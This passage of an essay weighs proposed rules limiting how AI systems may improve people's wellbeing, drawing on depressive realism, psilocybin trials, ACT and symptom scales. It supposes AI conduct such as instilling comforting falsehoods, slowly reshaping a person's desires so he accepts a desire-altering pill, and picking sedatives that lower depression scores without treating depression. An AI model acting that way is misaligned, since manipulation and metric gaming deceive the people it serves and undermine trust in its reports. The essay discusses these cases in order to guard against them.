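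In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) repeated the button task with newer methods. They tested 248 people online, according to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, and then 134 students. In the online group, people with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control more, the opposite of the 1979 result. Among the students, depression made little difference.

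The depressed students in the original study may simply have pressed less often. Suppose the light comes on in three rounds out of four whether or not anyone presses. Someone who presses in 36 of 40 rounds sees the light follow a press about 27 times, while someone who presses in 10 rounds sees this seven or eight times and so has fewer coincidences to mistake for control. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* defends this explanation, on which depressed people avoid the illusion because they are passive, not because they judge better.

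### Positive illusions

Some psychologists think that a mildly flattering view of oneself is part of mental health. In 1988 Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that most healthy people overrate their own qualities, their control over events and their prospects. They claimed that these positive illusions help people to be happy, care for others and work productively. Part of their evidence came from research on depressive realism, and that evidence has since become much weaker.

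Critics also questioned whether the illusions help. In 1995 Randall Colvin, Jack Block and David Funder compared people's descriptions of themselves with what friends and trained observers thought of them. People who saw themselves more favorably than others did had poorer social skills and were less well adjusted. The view that the illusions help still has defenders, including McKay and Dennett, who looked for false beliefs that evolution might have favored for their own sake and concluded that positive illusions were the only good candidate among those they examined.

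A strict ban on unsupported beliefs would cover much ordinary self-esteem. *What Makes a Belief Delusional?* groups excessively positive beliefs about oneself with clinical delusions because both are badly grounded. The rule restricts only what an AI instills, so people could keep the illusions they already have. But it would stop an AI from telling a nervous amateur pianist that she plays beautifully when she doesn't.

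Confidence is harder to classify when it makes success more likely. Suppose a woman has a 40 percent chance of getting a job if she expects to fail at the interview and a 60 percent chance if she expects to do well. An AI could give her both figures, and if they made her more confident, she would believe nothing false. Telling her that she was almost certain to get the job might raise her chance a little further, but the rule would forbid it.

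### Correcting distorted thinking

In Beck's account of CBT, depressed people's thoughts are distorted and therapy corrects them. Depressive realism was the most direct challenge to this account, and its failure removes one reason to suspect that CBT teaches patients comforting falsehoods.

But it doesn't prove Beck right. In Moore and Fresco's analysis, even depressed people leaned toward optimism, by 0.14 standard deviations compared with 0.29 for the others, while a theory of gloomy distortion would predict a lean toward pessimism. These laboratory tasks also have little to do with the things that worry depressed people, such as whether their marriage is failing. Depression often follows real losses, so some of the gloomy thoughts patients bring to therapy are true.

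Whether CBT follows the rule therefore depends on what the therapist does with each thought. Nadia's thought record follows it, because the evidence against her stayed on the form and the principal's visit could have gone badly. A therapist who treated every painful thought as an error would sometimes replace a true belief with a false one. If a man with terminal cancer thinks he will die within the year, the therapist should leave that thought alone and ask whether it follows that the year is worthless.

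Drug treatment has a worse record on this point. Many doctors told patients that an SSRI would correct a shortage of serotonin. Some patients found this reassuring, but researchers have never established that it is true. An AI bound by the rule could not offer patients this explanation.

### A course of psilocybin

Psilocybin acts mainly on one type of serotonin receptor, and a large dose alters perception, emotion and the sense of self for about six hours. In a typical trial, a patient first meets a therapist several times to talk about the patient's life and what to expect. On the day of the dose, the patient takes a capsule and lies on a couch in a quiet room, usually with eyeshades and music, while the therapist sits nearby and says little. In the following days they discuss what happened. The patient may have only one or two dosing sessions.

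Compass Pathways has run the largest trials, all in people whose depression had not improved on other drugs. In 2022 Guy Goodwin, who led the earlier survey of emotional blunting and was by then the company's chief medical officer, published its phase 2 trial with colleagues. Patients took a single dose of 25, 10 or 1 milligrams of psilocybin. The 10-milligram dose was not clearly better than the 1-milligram dose, which is too weak to cause a trip. Two larger phase 3 trials followed. Psychiatric Times (2025) described the results of the first as the earliest phase 3 evidence on whether a classic psychedelic works, and Highly Capitalized's *Compass Pathways Advances in Second Phase 3 Trial for Psilocybin-Assisted TRD* (2026) gives the results of the second. The nonprofit Usona Institute tested psilocybin in major depression generally, against niacin, a vitamin that makes the skin flush.

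The table shows how many more points patients on 25 milligrams improved by on the 60-point Montgomery–Åsberg scale.

| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Advantage (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass, phase 2 (2022) | 233 | One dose against 1 mg, after 3 weeks | 6.6 (2.9 to 10.2) |
| Usona, phase 2 (2023) | 104 | One dose against niacin, after 6 weeks | 12.3 (7.2 to 17.5) |
| Compass, phase 3 (2025) | 258 | One dose against placebo, after 6 weeks | 3.6 (1.5 to 5.7) |
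| Compass, phase 3 (2026) | 581 | Two doses against two of 1 mg, after 6 weeks | 3.8 (1.8 to 5.8) |

The advantage was smaller in the larger trials. The phase 3 patients were hard to treat, since their current depressive episode had lasted more than three years on average (Psychiatric Times, 2026). Kuntz (2026) reports in *New 6-Month Data From Second Phase 3 Trial Confirms Rapid Effect* that 39 percent of those on the full dose in the second phase 3 trial improved by at least a quarter within six weeks, and their gains lasted to week 26. Functional unblinding probably explains part of the advantage, because few people could mistake a strong psychedelic for a placebo.

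The FDA is close to a decision on psilocybin. Usona submitted its application by early November 2026, and Compass completed its own on November 9 (Kuntz, 2026, *NDA Submission Complete*). Both companies have vouchers for a fast review that aims for a decision within two months, so the first ruling could come around the turn of the year. In late November, they were still competing for the first approval (Parrish, 2026, *Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?*). In Australia, authorized psychiatrists have been able to prescribe psilocybin for treatment-resistant depression since 2023.

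### Whether beliefs change

After taking a psychedelic, many people feel they have met an ultimate reality. In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021) tried to measure whether such convictions last. They recruited people about to attend a psychedelic ceremony and asked them, before and after, to rate their agreement with statements, for example that another realm exists beyond the physical world or that all things have some form of mind. Answers moved away from the view that everything is physical by 0.33 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.46 after six months. Among people taking a psychedelic for the first time, the shift after six months was 0.73.

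The study had 866 respondents, but its comparison over time includes only 122 of them and has no control group that went without the drug. The setting also seems to have mattered. People who felt emotionally in tune with the others at the ceremony changed their beliefs more, and the strength of this link depended on how readily they conformed to their peers. Some of them may have picked up the beliefs of the people around them.

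Timmermann's team also had data from a randomized trial in depression. Thirty patients received two 25-milligram doses of psilocybin, and 29 took the SSRI escitalopram daily along with two tiny doses of psilocybin. Beliefs shifted by 0.45 standard deviations in the psilocybin group and by a statistically insignificant 0.2 in the escitalopram group. The difference between the groups was just significant on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction, but would not have been significant on the usual two-tailed test.

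Surveys that rely on people's memories of their earlier beliefs show much larger changes. In one, 36 percent of respondents said they had been nonbelievers before their psychedelic experience, and 13 percent said they still were. But the researchers had advertised it as a survey about belief change, which would attract people whose beliefs had changed.

Nayak, White and colleagues (2024) avoided both problems in *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*. They surveyed people who were planning to take psilocybin outside a laboratory, and their advertisement didn't mention beliefs. Among the 657 who answered again two to three months afterward, the share of atheists went from 24 to 25 percent and the share of believers from 46 to 47 percent. Views on whether the mind is physical hardly changed. People did become more willing to attribute consciousness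 to other things. On a scale from −3 to 3, average agreement that some insects are conscious rose from 0.85 to 1.38, and agreement rose less for fungi and plants.

This is better evidence, but more than nine in ten of the nearly 8,000 people who filled in the first questionnaire dropped out, and there was again no comparison group. Most participants had taken psychedelics before and may have changed their minds years earlier. In the small group of first-time users, belief that everything is physical did weaken. Nayak and colleagues warn against using their results to relax ethical safeguards.

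The two studies are compatible if the drug makes beliefs easier to change and the setting determines whether and how they change. An experienced user at home with friends has little reason to revise his view of the universe, while a newcomer at a ceremony among people who speak of spirits has more. A clinic is somewhere in between, so the therapist's own views are important.

### Letheby's reply

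The journalist Michael Pollan asked in 2015 whether psychedelic therapy was "foisting a comforting delusion on the sick and dying". He had in mind trials in which patients with terminal illnesses lost much of their fear of death, some of them because they now felt sure that consciousness survives it. The philosopher Chris Letheby turned the worry into an argument. Letheby (2022), in *Naturalistic Entheogenics*, a summary of his book *Philosophy of Psychedelics*, states it roughly as follows:

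1. Naturalism is true: the mind is physical, and there are no gods, souls or spirits.
2. If a treatment leaves people with badly founded beliefs, doctors should hesitate to recommend it.
3. If naturalism is true, psychedelic therapy does leave people with badly founded beliefs.
4. So doctors should hesitate to recommend psychedelic therapy.

One can avoid the conclusion by rejecting naturalism, as the religious scholar Huston Smith did. Letheby accepts naturalism and finds the second step plausible. He rejects the third step because he thinks the benefit comes mainly from a loosened sense of self, not from beliefs about another reality.

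His case starts from the finding that patients who have what researchers call a mystical-type experience tend to improve most, and that having one predicts improvement better than the dose does. A purely chemical effect on the brain would not obviously produce that pattern. But a person can score high on the questionnaire for such experiences without believing anything supernatural. Pollan did so and remained a naturalist. Some patients also recover without any vision of another reality, so supernatural beliefs can't be essential to recovery.

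Letheby argues that the ordinary sense of self weakens in all of these experiences. In one online survey, improvement in depression and anxiety correlated more strongly with feelings of insight into one's own life than with mystical feelings. Psychedelics can also make people better at watching their thoughts without accepting them, and the brain networks that change in successful treatment are ones researchers link to the sense of self. He thinks the brain interprets everything through a model of who the person is, and that this model becomes rigid and harsh in depression and addiction. The drug loosens the model for several hours, and the person may settle on a better one. One smoker realized during a session that he wasn't essentially "a smoker".

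The evidence for this is mostly correlational. Hopeful people might both have stronger experiences and recover better, whatever happens to their sense of self. A 2024 study, *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics and wellbeing*, is evidence against the claim. People who had used psychedelics reported higher wellbeing, and their belief that reality is fundamentally mental statistically mediated the link. The study compared past use with present beliefs, so it can't show which came first, but Timmermann and colleagues found that people whose beliefs shifted more gained more in wellbeing.

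One case that Letheby quotes shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Lisa, a woman in her fifties who drank heavily and had suffered abuse, heard an inner voice during a psilocybin session telling her that she was a perfect creation of the universe. It answered each of her objections until she accepted this. Her self-critical thoughts faded, and more than a year later she was still drinking less. Letheby can say that she was helped by a kinder view of herself, which she had good reason to adopt. But she reached that view through a claim about the universe for which she had no evidence, and she may not have reached it otherwise.

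Letheby accepts that some apparent insights on psychedelics may help people without being accurate, for example a sudden "memory" of a childhood event that never happened. He thinks that a session alone never justifies such a belief and that the patient has to examine it soberly afterward. But he argues that the treatment also brings knowledge. Someone who has felt their usual self dissolve knows directly that it can change, and someone who is less depressed will meet more people and find out more about the world. He calls the experiences "epistemically innocent", the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti's term for states that have flaws but bring knowledge a person could hardly get another way.

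If Letheby is right, psilocybin passes the rule for most patients, as long as someone helps them check what they think they have discovered. An AI could do this much as Nadia's therapist did, by asking what else would be true if the belief were true.

### Beliefs that are false but helpful

The philosophers Owen Flanagan and George Graham call the visions metaphysical hallucinations but reject the second step of the argument. According to Letheby, their paper *Truth and Sanity* (2017) holds that whether the beliefs are well founded matters much less than whether the treatment improves people's lives. This view has some force for someone with weeks to live. A woman who dies calmly, expecting to see her sister again, will never find out that she was wrong, and few of her remaining decisions depend on that belief.

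The argument is weaker for people with decades ahead of them, because they act on what they believe. Someone convinced that the universe takes care of him may stop saving money or seeing a doctor. Timmermann and colleagues mention that supernatural beliefs sometimes go with avoiding one's problems. In *Neuroexistentialism, Eudaimonics, and Positive Illusions*, Flanagan and Timothy Lane argue that a person flourishes by pursuing the good, the true and the beautiful together, and they worry about what to do when truth conflicts with the other two, as research on positive illusions suggests it can.

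Letting an AI instill helpful falsehoods would also cause a harm that a single doctor's kind lie does not. Once people knew the AI was allowed to do this, they would have reason to doubt anything reassuring it told them, even when it was true. The lonely man could no longer take comfort when it told him that a friend had asked after him.

### Religion and beliefs that nobody can check

Religious consolation is the hardest case for the rule. A widow believes that she will see her dead husband again, and her priest tells her she will. If the rule forbids only false beliefs, nobody can check whether it applies. If it also forbids unsupported beliefs, somebody has to decide what counts as support, and a naturalist and a Catholic will disagree. An AI that enforced the naturalist's answer would refuse to offer the consolation that hospital chaplains offer every day.

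Psychedelic visions raise the same difficulty. Vintiadis (2024), in *Delusional beliefs and psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, draws on Bortolotti's view that a delusion need not be false and that proving one false is harder than people think. No experiment can settle Premise 1 of Letheby's argument. Letheby assumes it to show that his defense works even in the least favorable case, but an AI's makers would be imposing it on everyone.

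A better version of the rule would restrict what the AI does, whether or not the belief is true. The AI may not present something as better established than it is, or try to give people a belief because it would comfort them. It could still help the widow in her own terms, by finding the psalm she half remembers, asking what her husband believed, or putting her in touch with the priest. It could not tell a grieving atheist that his wife was waiting for him. This version lets sincere believers keep their religion, and it still forbids the lie about the lonely man's friends.

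The rule should also apply to bleak beliefs. A depressed woman may be sure that God is punishing her with her illness, a belief no better supported than the widow's hope. The AI may say that it knows of no evidence for this, and that many people who share her faith don't believe it. It should not replace the belief with a cheerful one, such as that God sent the illness to make her stronger.

A psilocybin session is different because any new belief comes from the patient's own experience. Timmermann and colleagues think researchers and clinics may have a duty to warn people beforehand that their beliefs could change. An AI could arrange a session for a dying atheist who had heard this warning, as long as it chose a setting that didn't push her toward any view. If she came to believe in an afterlife, the AI should neither confirm the belief nor try to talk her out of it. If she asked about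 the evidence, it should answer honestly.

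## Acceptance and commitment therapy and changes in what people want

People can also become content without believing anything false, if they stop wanting what they lack. The seventh candidate rule allows an AI to help people get what they want, but forbids it from making them content by changing what they want.

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a case that shows why someone might want such a rule. In it, he is married to Sam, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would replace all these attachments with a taste for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He would be more satisfied over his lifetime, so if satisfaction is all that matters, he should take it. Unlike Nozick's machine, the pill would not deceive him, since he really would be doing the things he wanted to do.

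*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, which discusses a version of this example, defends refusing the pill on the grounds that we have reason to satisfy the desires people have, but no reason to create new desires just to satisfy them. A teenager who starts smoking neglects his future self, because he will probably care about his lungs at fifty whether or not he smokes. Arneson neglects nobody by refusing the pill, because the contented television watcher will exist only if he takes it.

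The rule forbids the pleasure electrode at full strength because the current changes what people want as well as how they feel. The woman with the thalamic electrode, for example, neglected her family to use it. The rule permits a mild constant current if the person goes on wanting the same things, so it would need to be combined with another rule. Among accepted treatments, the hardest case for the rule is ACT, which doesn't try to make people feel good.

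### Why trying to feel better can backfire

The American psychologist Steven Hayes and his colleagues have developed ACT since the 1980s. In *Psychological Flexibility as a Unified Model of Human Functioning*, Hayes, Strosahl and Wilson (2012) argue that pain is a natural part of life and that people add needless suffering by fighting it. They call this fight experiential avoidance, which means being unwilling to stay in contact with one's own feelings, thoughts, memories or bodily sensations, and trying to change them when there is no immediate need to.

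Their explanation starts from language. A frightened animal runs from the thing that frightens it, and nothing suggests that it also tries to escape its own fear. People can name their fear and judge it to be bad, so they try to escape it too. Parents encourage this when they tell a child to stop crying or say there is nothing to be afraid of.

Avoidance fails in several ways. Someone who tries not to think of red cars has to keep red cars in mind, and in experiments people who suppress a thought later have it more often than people who don't. Other experiences, such as the memory of a panic attack, can't be controlled at will. Sometimes avoidance works but does too much harm, as when a survivor of abuse keeps painful memories away by never getting close to anyone. A man who takes drugs to dull his grief for his father can't change the death. Hayes and colleagues accept that avoidance can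 be useful in some settings, as it can be for an emergency room nurse in the middle of a shift, but they object that people who find relief in it go on to use it everywhere.

In one analysis, experiential avoidance accounted for 16 to 28 percent of the variation in behavioral health problems. This is only a correlation, and the problems may cause some of the avoidance, since people in great distress have more to avoid.

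### Six processes and one aim

ACT replaces avoidance with six skills, which Hayes and colleagues call processes.

| Process | What the person practices |
|---|---|
| Acceptance | Letting a painful feeling be there, with some curiosity, without trying to remove it |
| Defusion | Noticing a thought as a thought, and not as a fact about the world |
| Contact with the present moment | Bringing attention back from the past or future to what is happening now |
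| Self-as-context | Noticing that they are the one having these experiences, and are more than any story about themselves |
| Values | Choosing how they want to live, for example as a loving father |
| Committed action | Doing things that express those values, and starting again after a lapse |

ACT differs most from CBT in its use of defusion. Nadia's therapist helped her check whether she was a bad teacher. An ACT therapist would not try to answer that question and might instead ask her to say "I'm having the thought that I'm a bad teacher", or to repeat the word "bad" aloud for half a minute until it was only a noise. Hayes and colleagues report that this exercise usually makes such a thought less believable and less distressing. They also describe an experiment in which people read aloud the sentence "I cannot walk around this room" while walking around the room, and then tolerated pain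 better. These exercises would give Nadia no evidence about her teaching, so the strict reasons rule would forbid defusion along with exposure therapy.

The aim of all six processes is psychological flexibility. A person is flexible, however good or bad they feel, if they can stay in touch with their feelings and still do, or stop doing, what their values require.

### Singing with a bad back

Ruth, an invented patient, is 58 and has had back pain for seven years. She used to sing in a choir and look after her grandson on Saturdays, and she plans to do both again when the pain is gone. Three specialists have found nothing more to treat. She rests on bad days, and also on good days to avoid making the pain worse.

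The therapist asks Ruth to list everything she has done to control the pain, how much each thing helped that week, and how much it has helped over seven years. Most of them helped for a day or two. She also lists what she has lost by doing these things, with the choir and the Saturdays at the top.

Next she practices paying attention to the pain for a few minutes at a time. She notices that it moves and changes, and that she keeps thinking "I can't sit through a rehearsal" when she feels it. She learns to recognize this as a thought she often has. She also notices that she existed before the pain began and is the same person who sang, though for years she has introduced herself as someone with a bad back.

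The therapist then asks what she would want her life to be about if the pain stayed. Ruth talks about making music with other people, and about being a grandmother her young grandson knows well. On Thursday she goes to the choir for twenty minutes and stands at the back near the door. Her pain is 6 out of 10 at home and 7 at the rehearsal. The next week it is 8 and she stays away. The week after, she goes again.

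Six months later Ruth sings most Thursdays and has her grandson every other Saturday. Her average pain is still 6. The therapy has failed if judged by her pain score, but it has succeeded in ACT's terms.

### What happened to Ruth's desires

An electrode in the brain can give a person a pleasant feeling without improving the rest of their life. Ruth got her life back, though she still had the feeling she had wanted to lose. An AI that aimed at psychological flexibility would have no reason to use the electrode, because stimulating the brain this way is an extreme form of avoiding pain.

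The AI could not use acceptance to relieve pain either. Hayes and colleagues warn that clients often try acceptance as a new way to get rid of a feeling, thinking that the feeling will go away if they let it stay long enough. Hayes and colleagues don't count this as acceptance. An AI that taught acceptance to raise a client's mood score would be making the same mistake.

Yet ACT would violate a strict rule about desires. Ruth's wish to be free of pain had determined what she did for seven years, and after therapy it no longer did. She still had the wish, since she would take a cure tomorrow, so one could say that only its influence had changed. But her desires would look very different to an inspector who judged them by her behavior.

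The work on values is a more direct problem for the rule. Hayes and colleagues avoid the common phrase "values clarification" because it suggests that clients already have finished values to find. They prefer "construction". In their example, a therapist's questions help a client see, for the first time, that a fulfilling career could be part of being a good parent, because of what it would show the children. The therapy may therefore change what the client wants, by making them want the career more than before.

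As a safeguard, therapists try to weaken choices that rest on guilt or obedience, such as "My mother wants me to value Z", according to the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science's *The Six Core Processes of ACT*. Hayes and colleagues add that values are associated with good clinical results only when people regard them as their own choice. A sensible rule would permit this kind of help and forbid Arneson's pill, but it can't distinguish them by whether desires change, because both change desires.

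### How well it works

A-Tjak and colleagues (2015), in *A meta-analysis of the efficacy of acceptance and commitment therapy*, pooled 39 randomized trials with 1,821 patients and found an overall effect size of 0.57. ACT did not differ significantly from CBT. Gloster, Walder and colleagues (2020), in *The empirical status of acceptance and commitment therapy*, reviewed 20 meta-analyses covering 12,477 people and also found ACT generally better than the comparison conditions other than CBT.

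The Swedish psychologist Lars-Göran Öst was less impressed. His 2014 review, *The efficacy of Acceptance and Commitment Therapy*, covered 60 trials and found an effect size of 0.42, down from 0.68 in his 2008 review. He judged that the trials had not improved in quality and that ACT was not yet well established for any disorder, though it was probably efficacious for chronic pain and tinnitus. Supporters of ACT replied that his review contained so many errors that researchers should set it aside.

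A much larger analysis suggests that his worry about quality was justified. Borgogna, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-cultural incremental effects meta-analysis of acceptance and commitment therapy for depression*, combined 263 studies with 21,830 participants and found weaker effects in the better studies. The result also depends heavily on what researchers compare ACT with:

| Review | ACT compared with | Effect size |
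|---|---|---|
| A-Tjak and colleagues | Waiting list | 0.82 |
| A-Tjak and colleagues | Usual care | 0.64 |
| A-Tjak and colleagues | Psychological placebo | 0.51 |
| Öst | Other cognitive or behavioral therapies | 0.16 (not significant) |
| Borgogna and colleagues, trials aimed at depression | Waiting list or similar | 1.10 |
| Borgogna and colleagues, trials aimed at depression | Active comparison | 0.35 |

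Borgogna and colleagues also found that depression eased by 0.61 compared with waiting lists in trials where it was not the main target. That fits the idea that people feel better as a by-product of living differently, but almost any helpful therapy might have this effect.

For people like Ruth the evidence is mixed. *The efficacy of acceptance and commitment therapy for chronic pain* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33 trials and found effect sizes of 0.59 for physical function and 0.44 for pain intensity. The theory would predict a larger effect on function, though the gap is small and patients' pain fell more than Ruth's did. *The efficacy of a clustered group-based acceptance and commitment therapy*, a trial with 122 patients, resembles her case more closely. It found no significant effect on pain or quality of life, but patients accepted their pain more (0.32) and did somewhat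 more despite it (0.23). Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, included five ACT studies in its review of psychological treatments for chronic pain and rated all their evidence very low in quality.

Researchers know least about ACT's effect on patients' values, which is the part that matters most for a rule about desires. Sanabria‐Mazo, Rodríguez‐Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Do Acceptance‐ and Mindfulness‐Based Interventions Improve Psychological Flexibility*, reviewed 60 trials in chronic pain. Acceptance improved by 0.41 to 0.77, depending on when researchers measured it. Effects on values and on committed action were not significant, but only four trials had measured each. With so few trials, nobody has shown whether ACT changes patients' values.

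### A questionnaire that may measure distress

Most trials measure flexibility with a short questionnaire, the Acceptance and Action Questionnaire. Its second version includes the statement "Worries get in the way of my success". A person might agree because they handle worries rigidly, or because they have a lot of them. Wolgast (2014), in *What does the Acceptance and Action Questionnaire (AAQ-II) really measure?*, tested the items alongside others written to measure distress and acceptance, and suggested that the questionnaire mostly measures distress. Tyndall, Waldeck and colleagues (2019), in *The Acceptance and Action Questionnaire-II (AAQ-II) as a measure of experiential avoidance*, surveyed 524 people online and found that the questionnaire's items were more closely related to depression, anxiety and stress than the items of another avoidance measure were.

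If they are right, part of the evidence for ACT is circular. McCracken, Yu and Vowles (2022) report in *New generation psychological treatments in chronic pain* that gains in flexibility help explain why patients improve. But if flexibility scores partly measure distress, this partly means that patients improved because they were less distressed.

The flaw would matter even more to an AI. A person kept blissful by an electrode would be unlikely to say that worries got in their way, so they would probably do as well on this questionnaire as on a symptom scale. A count of Ruth's rehearsals would be harder to distort.

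### Sour grapes

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster raised a deeper objection to contentment of this kind in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they aren't ripe. Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences. People come to want only what they can get, without noticing the change, so the fox's indifference is not evidence about whether the grapes would have been good for him. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point about people in lasting poverty, who may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and report little dissatisfaction. Their contentment is then a result of injustice, so it isn't evidence that they are treated justly.

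Ruth's contentment may also hide a problem that could be fixed. Perhaps a fourth specialist would have found a treatable cause. Or suppose she cleans offices, and her back hurts because her employer won't replace a heavy machine. If therapy helps her live with the pain, the employer might feel less pressure to replace it. Researchers have tested ACT for stress at work, where it could easily become a substitute for better working conditions.

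Hayes and colleagues can reply that acceptance applies to feelings, and that they expressly distinguish it from resignation. The cleaner can accept that her back hurts and still file a complaint. She may find complaining easier if she is no longer trying to avoid the anxiety it causes. One of their examples is a person who values equality between men and women and works for it despite the chance of never seeing it, whereas the fox would have dropped the cause as soon as it looked hopeless.

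The fox is a good example of experiential avoidance. He escapes disappointment by changing his opinion of the grapes. An ACT therapist would encourage him to feel the disappointment, which means admitting that he wanted the grapes.

But feelings and circumstances are harder to separate than this suggests. Hayes and colleagues also want clients to accept what they cannot change "inside and outside their skin", so someone has to judge which circumstances can't change. Sometimes this is easy. *Acceptance and commitment therapy for people with acquired brain injury* starts from the fact that these patients' distress is often realistic, and the aim is a valued life "without fighting against what is lost". By contrast, somebody could replace the cleaner's machine, but a therapist who sees her for an hour a week may never hear about it.

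An AI that talked with thousands of cleaners would hear about it often. It should help each cleaner with the pain if she asks, but also tell her what it knows about lighter machines, safety law and other people's complaints. Elster himself allowed that people may deliberately train themselves to want less, as the Stoics did, and thought this compatible with freedom. That defense applies only to someone who knows what she is giving up. A useful check is whether the desire would return if she could get what she had wanted. Ruth passes this check because she would take a cure if one were available.

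### Desires that people disown

Some people want to lose a desire permanently. Buprenorphine, a standard medicine for opioid addiction, acts on the same receptors as heroin, but more weakly and for longer. A steady dose prevents withdrawal and reduces craving without much of a high. A woman who takes it may be far more content, partly because she no longer wants heroin so badly. A strict rule against changing people's desires would forbid an AI from helping her get buprenorphine.

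The rule needs a distinction that the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew in a 1971 paper. People have first-order desires, for things such as heroin or sleep, and second-order desires, about what to want. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves the drug but wishes that the craving would not move her to act. When it does, she acts against her own will. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad of it. Buprenorphine removes the unwilling addict's craving, but it still gives her more of what she wants, because she did not want that craving to move her.

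*The Choice Point Model of Acceptance and Commitment Therapy*, a pilot study with hospital patients who had addictions, describes the aim of ACT as changing a patient's relationship with experiences such as craving. The craving may remain while she learns to act on something else. This interferes less with her desires than medication does, but a strong craving can still overcome her intention to resist it, and there is no reason to make her choose between ACT and medication. Patients can also come to reject the medicine. *I don't want to take buprenorphine for the rest of my life* is a case study of ACT with a client who was struggling to reduce a low dose.

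The rule could therefore let the AI weaken a desire the person wants to be rid of. This version permits buprenorphine and forbids giving Arneson the pill against his wishes. It would also have protected the woman with the thalamic electrode, who begged people to limit her access to the stimulator. But it permits wireheading for a healthy adult who sincerely wishes to want only the current.

Second-order desires can also be adaptive in Elster's sense, as B-19's may have been if he really wanted to stop being attracted to men. The check on sour grapes applies here too. If nobody had disapproved of B-19's desires, his wish to lose them would probably have faded. The heroin user also faces disapproval, but without it she would still have reason to quit, because the drug could kill her.

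An AI could get around even this by changing the second-order desires first. It might spend a year suggesting to Arneson that mountain biking was childish and his marriage dull, and offer him the pill once he had come to want it. To prevent this, the rule has to cover what people want to want. That raises the question of which version of a person should count, which is also a difficulty for formal models of changing preferences. The rule can't forbid all influence on second-order desires, because that would forbid the questions Ruth's therapist asked her. An AI that asked such questions could at least share the ACT therapist's suspicion of values adopted from others, and treat "my AI thinks I should want this" as no better a reason than "my mother wants me to".

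## Symptom scales and personal recovery as goals of treatment

Ruth's pain score stayed at 6 while she went back to her choir, so an AI told to lower that score would have had no reason to send her there. The eighth candidate rule forbids an AI from maximizing any rating or measurement of wellbeing. Psychiatry has experience with what this rule is meant to prevent. Researchers have judged depression treatments mainly by symptom scores for more than sixty years, and some doctors adjust drugs until the score is low enough.

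### What the scales count

The psychiatrist Max Hamilton published his depression scale in 1960 to test the first antidepressants. A clinician interviews the patient and scores 17 items. The table groups the items, using the point ranges in *Resilience and Attachment in Patients with Major Depressive Disorder and Bipolar Disorder*.

| Items | Most points possible |
|---|---|
| Depressed mood | 4 |
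| Guilt; suicidal thoughts | 8 |
| Trouble falling asleep, staying asleep, waking too early | 6 |
| Work and interests | 4 |
| Slowness; agitation | 6 |
| Anxiety, mental and bodily | 8 |
| Stomach trouble, tiredness and aches, sexual problems, weight loss | 8 |
| Worry about one's health; not recognizing that one is ill | 6 |

On the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, insomnia can add more points than depressed mood. Every item measures a problem, so a person who is thriving and a person who merely isn't ill both score 0. Only the item on work and interests deals with what the patient does all day, and no item covers friendships or coping with a bad week.

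The PHQ-9 is a questionnaire that patients fill in themselves. It lists the nine symptoms American psychiatrists use to define major depression, such as sleeping badly or too much. Patients rate how often each has been a problem over the past two weeks, from 0 to 3. They also rate how hard these problems have made work, home life and getting along with people, but that answer doesn't count toward the total.

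*The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale*, a 2004 review, found the scale's total score mostly reliable but many of its items poorly designed. It also judged the meaning of the total unclear because the items measure several different things. The review concluded, "It is time to retire the Hamilton depression scale," but researchers still use it.

### A sleeping pill as an antidepressant

Suppose a company tests a sleeping pill that does nothing for depression except improve sleep. These are invented average Hamilton scores:

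| Part of the scale | Before | After placebo | After sleeping pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sleep items | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Other 14 items | 17 | 11 | 11 |
| Total | 22 | 15 | 13 |

The pill improves sleep and beats placebo by two points on the symptom scale, about the average advantage of real antidepressants. Better sleep is worth having, and insomnia is a symptom of depression, but the total score doesn't show that the pill made anyone less sad.

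A small trial came close to testing whether a sedative can lower depression scores through the sleep items alone. *The selective orexin-2 antagonist seltorexant* (Recourt, de Boer and colleagues, 2019) reports giving 47 depressed patients a placebo, the sedating antihistamine diphenhydramine, or seltorexant, a new drug that blocks a brain signal for wakefulness. After ten days, Hamilton depression scores had fallen by 3.6 points on placebo, 4.1 on the antihistamine and 5.5 on seltorexant. Without the sleep items, the falls were 2.3, 2.3 and 4.5, so the antihistamine's small advantage over placebo came entirely from those items, while seltorexant's did not. But only 13 patients took the antihistamine, and by the end it was hardly helping them fall asleep faster, so a stronger sedative might have lowered scores more.

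Later trials of seltorexant also reported depression scores without the sleep items. *Treatment effect and safety of seltorexant as monotherapy* (Mesens, Kezic and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 20-milligram dose beat placebo by 2.9 points on the Hamilton scale, and that some advantage remained without those items. Patients on 40 milligrams gained more sleep but less relief from depression. In a larger trial that the drug's maker, Johnson & Johnson, presented in 2025, its advantage on the Montgomery–Åsberg scale was 2.6 points, or 2.0 without the sleep item. The sleep item therefore accounted for about a quarter of the advantage.

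The Hamilton scale can also make a drug look less effective than it is. SSRIs can upset the stomach, disturb sleep and cause sexual problems. Østergaard (2023), in *Is the total score of the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale affected*, warns that clinicians may score these side effects as symptoms of depression.

### Goodhart's law

In the 1970s the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once governments rely on them to control the economy. This observation, now called Goodhart's law, is usually shortened to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

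The sleeping pill shows how this happens. Roughly:

change in score = change in depression + change in everything else the items pick up

When people recover without treatment, sleep and mood usually improve together, so the total score on a symptom scale is a fair guide to both. But if an AI chose among a thousand pills by the score alone, it would pick one that only sedates and lowers the sleep, anxiety and agitation items by 8 points over one that eases depression and lowers the total by 3. The more options the AI has, the more likely it is to find one that lowers the score without treating the illness.

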